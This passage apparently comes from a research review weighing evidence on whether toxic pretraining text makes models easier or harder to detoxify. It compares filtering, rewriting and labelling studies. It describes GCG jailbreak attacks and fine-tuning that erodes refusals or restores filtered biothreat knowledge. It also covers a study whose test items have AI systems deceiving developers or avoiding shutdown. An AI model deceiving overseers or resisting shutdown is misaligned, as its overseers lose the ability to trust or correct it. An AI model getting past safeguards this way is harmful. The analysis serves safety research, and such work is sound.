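Resampling is a weak test of the proposed mechanism because the classifier that picks the continuation is outside the model. A model that rarely writes toxic text produces more harmless drafts for the classifier to choose from, however it represents toxicity internally. PPLM is a better test because, like ITI, it depends on a direction in the model's own activations.

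The PPLM scores need careful interpretation because a measure based on the worst of 25 continuations changes little near the top of its scale. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a score of 87% would correspond to a 7.8% chance per continuation and 76% to 5.5%, so PPLM would have lowered the unfiltered model's toxicity by about 29%. The same conversion gives the filtered model a drop from 2.1% to 1.8%, or about 12%. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity fell by about half in both models. These figures are rough because real prompts vary a lot in how much they provoke toxic text, but they are consistent with a weaker version of the exposure hypothesis: the exposed model may have responded somewhat more to steering on toxic prompts, although it remained about three times as toxic as the filtered model.

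This result and the 4chan result could both be right, because the two studies changed C4 in opposite directions. Li and colleagues added 4chan text to unfiltered C4, the 0% mixture in their series, while Welbl and colleagues filtered text out of it. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher on Perspective, so nearly everything the strictest filter deleted was harmless by the usual standard. Toxicity after treatment could be highest in models with a little exposure to toxic text. It could be lower in models with almost none, which have little to suppress, and in models with a lot, which may represent toxicity more clearly. Neither study covers both ranges, and they used different treatments, so this is only a possible explanation. But Welbl and colleagues' result counts against the broader claim that removing toxic text from a corpus generally makes the treated model worse.

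The filtered models had a scoring advantage because Perspective both selected their training text and graded their output. Human ratings reduce this concern. Annotators judged 300 samples from each setting, and their average toxicity ratings largely agreed with the Perspective scores. However, they disagreed with high Perspective scores more often after strong detoxification, so the smallest differences in the table may mean little.

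The harm to general ability is harder to dismiss, because Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity raised the models' loss, especially on text by and about marginalised groups. The filtered models therefore had a higher loss than the unfiltered one even before treatment, so the table does not compare them at equal loss.

### Toxic output, detection and question answering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered less severely and measured more abilities. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources or filtering of the data. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter that deletes the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06). Their version of C4 kept the pages that the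 corpus's usual word list removes, and they tested that list separately.

The table shows average percentage changes relative to the model trained on the full data. The toxic output figures cover both kinds of RealToxicityPrompts openings and a set of templates about gender, race and religion.

| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
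| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |

Stricter filters greatly reduced toxic output and lowered the other two abilities by a few per cent. The pattern was the same on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, though the strictest filter there reduced toxic output by only 31%.

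Longpre and colleagues measured detection after fine-tuning each model on labelled examples, whereas Li and colleagues gave their models only four examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning made up for most of what the filtered models had missed. On ToxiGen, where a perfect detector would score 100, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 under the strictest filter. The score fell further on the final round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial hate speech, from 84.2 to 75.6. A developer who fine-tunes a model for moderation would therefore notice the filter's effect mainly on difficult cases.

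The inverse filter is the closest of these experiments to adding 4chan text, since it raises the toxic share of the data. It increased both toxic output and toxicity detection, as Li and colleagues later found when adding 4chan text. But the toxic share rose only slightly, from about 24% of the data scoring above 0.5 to about 26%, because the filter removed just the least toxic 8%. A 16% rise in toxic output is surprisingly large for such a small change.

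Chance may account for some of it, because each filter has only one training run. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one with the toxicity filters and one with the quality filters, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. On Social Bias Frames, the inverse filter's score of 93.2 is 2 points above one of these baselines and 0.1 above the other. Averaged over the four tests, the two baselines are almost equal, so the overall gain in detection seems more reliable than the gain on any one dataset.

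The clean text in the 4chan series had already been through roughly the filtering described in the word-list row, so adding /pol/ posts to it isn't the same as leaving the filter off. Welbl and colleagues also used the word-filtered version, so neither study shows how a model trained on the unfiltered crawl would respond to steering.

The two groups also got very different counts from the same classifier. Filtering at 0.5 removed 24% of Longpre and colleagues' C4, while only 0.6% of documents in Welbl and colleagues' C4 scored 0.5 or higher. The word list explains much of this difference, since it removes about 21% of the data in Longpre and colleagues' version. Changes to Perspective, or different ways of scoring long documents, may explain the rest. A threshold of 0.5 therefore does not correspond to a fixed share of toxic text.

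Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output only in models that had received no later treatment to reduce it. They nevertheless advise developers to prioritize detecting toxicity over reducing toxic output during pretraining, because later treatments can curb that output. Li and colleagues make much the same argument. Longpre and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues as part of the evidence that such treatments exist, but Welbl and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text remained less toxic than the others after treatment. The advice may still be right for building a classifier, but Longpre and colleagues did not test it for building a chatbot.

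### Controlling for the amount of text removed

A model trained on filtered data may do worse because it has less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge about their question-answering results. Their quality filters, which remove pages that don't resemble Wikipedia, books and similar sources, offer a partial check. A quality filter that kept 73% of C4 improved question answering and toxicity detection by 1.2% each, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% made both worse by about 2%. This suggests that the loss of data alone doesn't explain the decline, but removing poor pages could have helped enough to hide the harm from having less text.

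The same quality filters raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, which shows that toxic output depends on more than how much toxic text a filter removes. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on both quality and toxicity in the Pile, and training without them lowered toxic output by 6%.

A cleaner control is to delete an equal amount of harmless text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using small models that resemble BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The training data was about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and other text. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. One model was trained without these sentences, and another without an equal number of non-toxic ones.

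Both models did slightly worse than the baseline on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference. Bias fell significantly in the model trained without toxic sentences, and the control showed no comparable drop. They conclude that the drop came from removing toxic sentences rather than from shrinking the corpus.

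That conclusion is reasonable as far as quantity goes, but the control does not match the two sets of deleted sentences for subject. Toxic sentences presumably mention ethnic groups, religions and sex more often than a random sample does, so deleting them also removes text about the groups in the bias tests. Deleting harmless sentences about the same groups would separate the effect of hostility from that of subject. Trhlik and colleagues show the results as curves, and the only experiment they repeated with several random seeds was a different one, on gender balance.

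Trhlik and colleagues also did not measure toxic output, though the preference for stereotypes they measured is at least close to the subtle prejudice that ToxiGen covers. They applied two treatments that remove bias-related directions from a trained model, but not to the model trained without toxic sentences. Each of their pretraining runs takes about 30 processor-hours, so small models like these could be used to test whether exposure to toxic text makes such treatments work better without much compute.

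### Rewriting toxic passages

Rewriting a toxic passage can remove the abuse while keeping the information. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, rewrite their toxic sentences, and discarded the 0.42% that it could not detoxify. General performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that the rewrites made stereotypes more polite without removing them.

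*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more forceful method. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, rewrites each hateful statement. At each token, the method compares Qwen's predictions with those of a smaller model fine-tuned on the hateful originals, and lowers the scores of the tokens that the smaller model favours most relative to Qwen. It generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

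Although Shao and colleagues present this as cleaning pretraining data, they did not pretrain any models on the result. They fine-tuned four released models on the rewritten statements, so this is a detoxification method applied after ordinary pretraining, and the scores are treated toxicity. They used ToxiGen prompts and counted a prompt if at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. For the types of hate covered in the fine-tuning data, the results were:

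| Model | Untreated | After fine-tuning on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting score as 42%, but that is the score of the best competing methods. The untreated model scored 54%.

OPT-6.7B started out much more toxic than the other three models and ended up level with them. A toxic base model is evidently not always harder to detoxify. This agrees with the 4chan series, where all the copies had similar toxicity after SFT. The four models differ in almost everything else, so the comparison can't show what effect exposure to toxic text had.

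Fine-tuning on polite text was not enough. When Shao and colleagues rewrote the statements with an instruction alone, GPT2-XL's toxicity score fell only to 48%. The full method also made the model's output more repetitive, reducing the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.43 to 0.22. Some of the lower toxicity may therefore come from a narrower range of output. The model's MMLU score fell by 1 point.

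### Penalising toxic tokens during training

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, leave the toxic text in the corpus but train the model not to predict it. To find the text, they use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for slightly more. The score for token j of document i is

Sᵢⱼ = −(g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢⱼ

Here g_tox is the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic continuations, the direction in which changing the weights would make them more likely. g_safe is the same average for harmless continuations, and subtracting it cancels the influence of common words. ∇Lᵢⱼ is the gradient of the training loss on the token, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. (The paper includes the minus sign in its general formula but drops it later, probably by mistake.) A high score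 means that training on the token makes toxic output more likely relative to harmless output.

The method selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. The new model then trains on

L = −Σ log p(xⱼ) over ordinary tokens + λ Σ log p(xⱼ) over selected tokens

With λ set to 1, the model learns to predict ordinary text and to avoid predicting the selected tokens. The penalty appears to be essential. In a preliminary test on a 160-million-parameter model, Coalson and colleagues deleted whole documents chosen by an ordinary influence score. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half lowered it by 33% but badly damaged the model.

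The researchers trained four model designs from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, going through it four times. They also trained versions on conventionally filtered data, replacing documents that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify with clean text to keep the amount of data the same. To detoxify models after pretraining, they used DPO and RAD (reward-augmented decoding), in which a second model scores possible next tokens and shifts probability away from toxic ones. The table gives the percentage of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which Detoxify judged at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

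| Design | Ordinary | Ordinary + DPO | Ordinary + RAD | Filtered | IF-Guide | IF-Guide + DPO | IF-Guide + RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0 | 33.0 | 9.4 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5 | 40.3 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1 | 43.3 | 13.8 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3 | 47.8 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

On toxic prompts, the untreated filtered models were less toxic than the ordinary models with DPO. On non-toxic prompts, however, the three Pythia models with DPO were slightly less toxic than their filtered versions. The filtered models' scores probably understate their toxicity a little, because the same classifier filtered the data and graded the output. Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO or RAD to the filtered models. Doing so would have directly tested the exposure hypothesis with the amount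 of text held constant and no further pretraining.

They did apply both treatments to the IF-Guide models, which remained much less toxic than the ordinary models after the same treatment. But DPO and RAD removed a larger proportion of the toxicity from the ordinary models in all eight comparisons, and DPO raised the toxicity score of the Llama model trained with IF-Guide from 8.5% to 9.2%. As with PPLM, the more toxic models responded more to treatment but remained more toxic, although the IF-Guide models may have responded less because they had so little toxicity left to remove.

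These results don't show that a model does better without exposure, because IF-Guide models do train on toxic text, but to make it less likely. The models also seem to represent toxicity. Coalson and colleagues estimated a toxicity direction in the last layer of the Pythia-1B model trained with IF-Guide and steered along it. Steering one way had no effect, but steering the other way made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. IF-Guide is closer to the labelled pretraining that Prabhumoye and colleagues tested than to a filter, because both methods train the model on toxic text together with information that it is toxic.

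The comparison is not at equal loss either. IF-Guide raised Pythia-1B's perplexity on non-toxic web text from 18.7 to 22.2, a rise of 0.17 in loss, and the Llama model's from 17.8 to 23.0. DPO raised the ordinary models' perplexity by less than 1 point. Treating the ordinary models more aggressively might have closed part of the gap without raising perplexity more than IF-Guide did.

Coalson and colleagues also tried the penalty after ordinary pretraining, by fine-tuning finished models on up to 800 million more tokens. One of these models was a released Pythia-2.8B, pretrained on the Pile. The number of prompts with toxic continuations fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, compared with 6.8 to 10.4 when they used the penalty from the start. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. With this method, letting the model learn from toxic text first and applying the penalty later gave most of the reduction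 in toxicity and did far less damage to the model than using the penalty throughout pretraining.

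## Filtered models after safety training and further fine-tuning

Two chat models that seem equally safe at release may differ in safety after users fine-tune them, depending on their pretraining data. The experiments on this question mostly measure attack success rates rather than toxicity.

### The Safety Pretraining ablation

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Two classifiers rated the web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the team used the higher score. They trained one model on the raw data, one only on text that scored 0, and three on the score-0 text plus increasing amounts of new material they made from the unsafe text.

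The first addition was the text that scored 1 to 3, which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote as lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain why a subject is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. The second was dialogues, based on the text that scored 4 or 5, in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The third, called "moral education", was those dialogues rewritten as educational articles.

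The team then applied the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, to all five models. The benign fine-tuning came next and used the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Finally, the team gave the models harmful requests from four standard test sets, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer complied.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after GSM8K | Mean of nine general benchmarks |
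|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 + rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Score 0 + rewritten text + refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Score 0 + rewritten text + refusals + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone raised the attack success rate by 5 points, and each addition then lowered it. The benchmark scores hardly changed, so the filtered model's higher rate isn't due to a general loss of ability.

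Maini and colleagues report that all models had attack success rates near zero before the GSM8K mathematics training. But they also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled during that training, which would put its starting point at about 10%. Their chart of this stage compares the standard model with the full safety-pretraining recipe and omits the score-0 model, so it is unclear whether the 5-point gap appeared during the training or already existed.

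The published ablation also has no error bars, and the gap is small enough to need them. If the test used 500 requests, the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points from sampling alone, and repeating the pretraining could change the difference further. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much too large for sampling error to explain.

Maini and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may explain why fine-tuning on school mathematics makes a model more willing to help with a crime. GSM8K answers go straight into the solution, so training on them may make the model less likely to open with a refusal. If it opens by complying, it can go on to give the rest of a harmful answer.

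### What did the filtered model lack?

Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. This resembles Li and colleagues' exposure hypothesis, but the score-0 filter removes far more than toxic language.

Under the scoring instructions, a text scores 0 only if it is suitable for all audiences, including children, and contains no violence, adult themes or references to illegal activity. A "damn" or a casual mention of a stressful topic scores 1. Mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, as does a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. A brief mention of a weapon or a crime, or a prejudiced remark about a social group, scores 3. Slurs score 4 and hate speech scores 5.

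The classifiers also flag some harmless text because the team set them up to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Taking the higher of two scores makes the filter even stricter. The remaining training text contains little news, history or politics, and hardly anything about crime.

The 5-point gap therefore has two possible explanations. The filtered model may have needed unsafe text itself, including its abusive wording. Or it may have needed only text about the subjects of the test requests, such as hacking, fraud and violence, which the filter had largely removed. A model filtered this way would first encounter these subjects in safety training and might learn about them only superficially.

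The results with rewritten text support the second explanation. This text restores many of the subjects without the original wording, and the model trained on it had a lower attack success rate than the model trained on raw data. A model can evidently do better than the raw-data model on this test without training on toxic wording.

However, the rewrites also comment on why the material is harmful. They lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points compared with score-0 text alone, while raw data, which covers the same subjects without this commentary, lowered it by 5.0 points. Familiarity with the subjects could therefore account for about half of the improvement and the commentary for the rest, though the raw data also includes the most unsafe text, which the rewrites leave out.

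Two more models would help separate these effects. One would be trained on neutral rewrites that cover the same subjects without abuse or moral commentary. The other would be trained on the raw data with only the abusive passages removed, keeping the politics, medical advice and crime reports. The second model matters most to a developer considering an ordinary toxicity filter. If it performed as well as the raw-data model, the harm from score-0 filtering would have little to do with the loss of toxic language.

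### Labelling unsafe text

The most robust model in the paper did train on unsafe text, but Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in that text, about one for every 20 tokens, so that the model learned to predict the marker there. When the model generates an answer, their method, SafeBeam, keeps several partial answers and, at each step, discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the marker. Together with the added safety data, the marker training and SafeBeam reduced attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K to about 8%.

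When they used the marker only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. They conclude that a model must learn the association during pretraining. But they describe the comparison model as having standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education, which may explain some of the 22-point difference.

The result fits Prabhumoye and colleagues' finding that labelling toxic text works better than deleting it. The 4chan copies had no labels, although 4chan's distinctive style may have served as a rough substitute.

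### When the safety data enters pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied when to add safety data, using the same model size and the same kinds of data. Four models each trained on 600 billion tokens. One had the added safety data from the start. Two began with safe text only and switched to the mixture with safety data, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. The fourth trained on safe text throughout.

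With ordinary text generation, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four, and the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. The same two models did best after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 20% model had the lowest attack success rate. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the exact values.

The safe-only model's poor result is weak evidence about exposure to toxic text, though Sam and colleagues present it as agreeing with the 4chan series. That model's training data lacked the rewritten text and the refusals as well as the unsafe material. A model trained on refusals throughout pretraining should be better at refusing, whether or not toxic text is useful. One version of the experiment used only rewrites and refusals, without markers, so apparently none of those models were trained on the original unsafe text. The experiment doesn't include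 a model trained on raw data, which would have been the natural comparison.

The amount of safety data also differs between the models. The model with the earliest start trains on 600 billion tokens of the mixture with safety data, the one with the 20% start trains on 480 billion, and the one with the 60% start trains on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently give a safer model. That is a fair argument that timing matters among these three models, but it doesn't apply to the fourth, which had no safety data.

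The error bands show only the variation between five rounds of generating answers from the same model. The paper reports no repeated pretraining runs, which would take a lot of computing time because each run took 32 processors about a week.

### Separability and safety

Sam and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the safety data changed how clearly the models distinguished safe from unsafe text. They trained a probe on the last token's final-layer activations for 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, and measured how reliably it ranked unsafe texts above safe ones.

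Without markers, an earlier start made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate. The effect was larger with markers, and the model that had them from the start gave the cleanest separation. The method partly explains this result, because the markers depend on the same kind of safety score that the probe predicts. A model that learns to predict the markers is therefore also learning the probe's task.

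The model trained with safety data from the start separated the texts best, but the models that switched later were safer under ordinary generation, both as base models and after instruction tuning. In the 4chan series, too, the copy that recognised toxicity best was not the least toxic after treatment.

With SafeBeam, however, the model trained on safety data from the start was the safest at all three stages. SafeBeam relies on the model's own estimate of whether a text is becoming unsafe, so a sharper distinction between safe and unsafe text should help it directly. Ordinary generation does not explicitly use that estimate. This result supports part of Li and colleagues' mechanism, that a clearer internal concept helps methods that use it. But Sam and colleagues made the concept clearer with labels and safety data, which leaves open whether unlabelled toxic text would have the same effect.

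### Refusing questions about a filtered subject

Under the exposure hypothesis, a model trained without a subject should be harder to teach how to respond to it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing medical text from educational web pages and training models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which models this small can barely use.

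They compared three filters. The first deleted whole medical documents. The second kept medical tokens as context but didn't train the model to predict them. The third replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and it was the most thorough. With this filter, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

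Next, the researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model that had seen medical tokens only as context refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

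Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse in general rather than to refuse medical questions. This is relevant to the comparison with *Safety Pretraining*, whose filter also removed text in pieces larger than single tokens. A document filter leaves scattered medical sentences in pages about other subjects, which could make the boundary between what the model has learned and what it hasn't less clear. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation directly.

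They suggest the placeholder model did so well because refusing medical questions only requires it to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from their training. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

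By the same reasoning, the result shouldn't extend to toxicity. A sentence that demeans a minority usually consists of words the model has seen thousands of times in harmless text. The model can't recognise it by unfamiliar vocabulary, so it needs some understanding of what makes the sentence hostile. Rathi and Radford therefore see no conflict between their findings and those of Li and colleagues.

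Their test also differs from the one in *Safety Pretraining* in that they measured refusals straight after refusal training, without first fine-tuning the models on unrelated data. It is unknown how long the filtered model's refusals would last.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of filtering last through much heavier fine-tuning. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last part of training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

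On multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about half. MMLU scores fell by only about 1 point.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is the opposite of the GSM8K result, where filtering was followed by a higher attack success rate after benign fine-tuning.

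Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models to restore the missing knowledge, and compared them with a model that had been through "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed about 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to match the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

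Filtering out knowledge also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from an Anthropic model's training data. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is again 25%. They left testing resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

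### Why knowledge and manner may differ

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the exposure hypothesis applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to comply with any request. Knowledge of how a virus spreads consists of specific facts that appear in a small part of the training data. If that part is removed, fine-tuning on harmless data can't supply the facts, because that data doesn't contain them either.

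A model can write abuse using only ordinary vocabulary and grammar, and the knowledge that groups of people exist and that some people dislike them. Even Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model continued many toxic prompts with toxic text. Complying with requests is an even more general behaviour, since nearly all instruction tuning teaches it. Filtering can make these behaviours less likely, but it can't make a model incapable of them, so developers still need later training to suppress them.

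To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of the instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, a standard one and one trained on filtered text. They made five passes through 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than the standard one, and it was more easily misled by examples in the prompt. The contrast with the biology models fits their hypothesis, but the two sets of models differ in size, training data and filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of text removed.

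Different grading may also explain why filtering seemed harmful in one study and slightly helpful in the other. The judge in *Safety Pretraining* checked whether an answer was an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour, but not whether the instructions would work. Confident but useless bomb-making instructions from a filtered model could therefore count as a successful attack. O'Brien and colleagues' judge also rated how correct and specific each answer was. Filtering out text about crime could make a model more willing to help criminals but less able to do so, and the two judges would weigh those effects differently.

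Toxicity is a propensity on this account, so the success of filtering in biology is no reason to expect the same from a toxicity filter. That success also doesn't show that adding toxic text helps. Filtering toxic text may have little effect on durability either way, and the later safety training may matter much more.

### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines a different propensity, testing whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems becomes more likely to behave badly itself. It compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which show AI systems acting against their developers' intentions for one model and acting as intended for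 the other.

The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The team wrote synthetic documents about the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles, but not about those in a second set, drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
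|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary + misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary + well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, but more than the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. This reversed the order of the first two models, much as happened with the clean and 10% 4chan copies. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training.

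The parallel provides only indirect evidence about toxic text. The added documents describe how AI systems behave and need not contain any abuse. They also explain why the AI rejected the alternative action, so even the misaligned examples contain information about the choice that raw forum posts would lack. In the test, the model chooses between two written options, whereas the toxicity tests score text that the model writes freely. Each model had a single pretraining run, and the error bars reflect only variation across prompt wordings.

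The reversal didn't hold in every version of the experiment. When Tice and colleagues added the synthetic text only near the end of base-model training, some of the models trained on text about misaligned AI remained more misaligned after post-training. If toxic text has the same effect, adding it late could make a model more toxic even after detoxification. Li and colleagues did not vary when they added the 4chan posts during training, so their results can't rule this out.

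## Resistance to adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt, often called a jailbreak, is deliberately worded to get past a model's defences. A person or a program can search for such wording. Nobody wrote the RealToxicityPrompts openings for this purpose, though some of them draw out abuse. A detoxified model that rarely insults anyone in normal use might still do so when given an adversarial prompt, so low toxicity after detoxification doesn't show that a model is robust.

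### What AdvBench measures

Li and colleagues tested robustness with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how the last part of pretraining affects later safety training, uses AdvBench's 520 prompts to test whether models refuse. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) lists AdvBench among its jailbreak benchmarks and puts RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen in a separate group.

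An AdvBench attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request, so polite instructions for a crime count as a success and a string of insults counts as a failure. The benchmark therefore tests whether the benefit of 4chan text extends to a different kind of safety, and can't confirm the toxicity results.

### The attack on the 4chan copies

Li and colleagues ran an automated attack called GCG on the clean copy and the 10% copy, each with and without strong steering against toxicity, using 200 AdvBench requests. GCG is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has access to the model's internals, as anyone does with an openly released model.

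| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strong steering | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% | 34 points |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% | 43.5 points |

Steering clearly made both copies harder to attack. Even the smaller drop, 34 points, is more than seven times its standard error. Li and colleagues also conclude that toxic pretraining text can make a model more resistant to adversarial prompts, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

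The unsteered rates are hard to interpret on their own. Neither copy had received any safety training, so the attack had no safeguards to defeat. A base model may continue a harmful request, and when it doesn't comply, it has more likely drifted off topic than refused. Li and colleagues don't report how often the same requests succeeded without the attack, so we can't tell how much the attack added. They also don't explain how they judged whether a completion was harmful, which matters because models this small can rarely write working instructions for anything.

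The paper also doesn't say whether the attack took the steering into account. If the attack prompts were developed against the unsteered model and then reused on the steered one, a determined attacker would achieve higher success rates than both of those reported with steering.

### Could the gap be chance?

With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests for the clean copy and 77 of 200 for the 10% copy. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

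√[(0.46 × 0.54 + 0.385 × 0.615) / 200] ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 17 points. Two equally robust models would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight.

The 10% copy's success rate fell by 9.5 points more than the clean copy's, but this difference combines four measured rates and has a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

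The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. Li and colleagues presumably used the same 200 requests for every model, and some requests are harder than others for any attacker. In a paired comparison, only the requests on which the two copies differ count as evidence. If their results were independent, the copies would differ on about 98 of the 200 requests. If they differed on fewer than about 58, the gap would be significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues could check this from their existing results, but they published only the totals.

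A paired comparison would still not account for random variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ in how well they resist adversarial prompts, and Li and colleagues do not state whether they attacked both runs of each mixture or only one.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took the one-billion-parameter base models that Magnusson and colleagues had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each dataset. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections and counted how often each model failed to refuse.

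A single model's rate estimated the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets by testing one model from each, the order disagreed with the averages of all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time.

For a difference between two single models, an error of 3.44 points each becomes √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. Adding this to the sampling error for the 4chan copies gives

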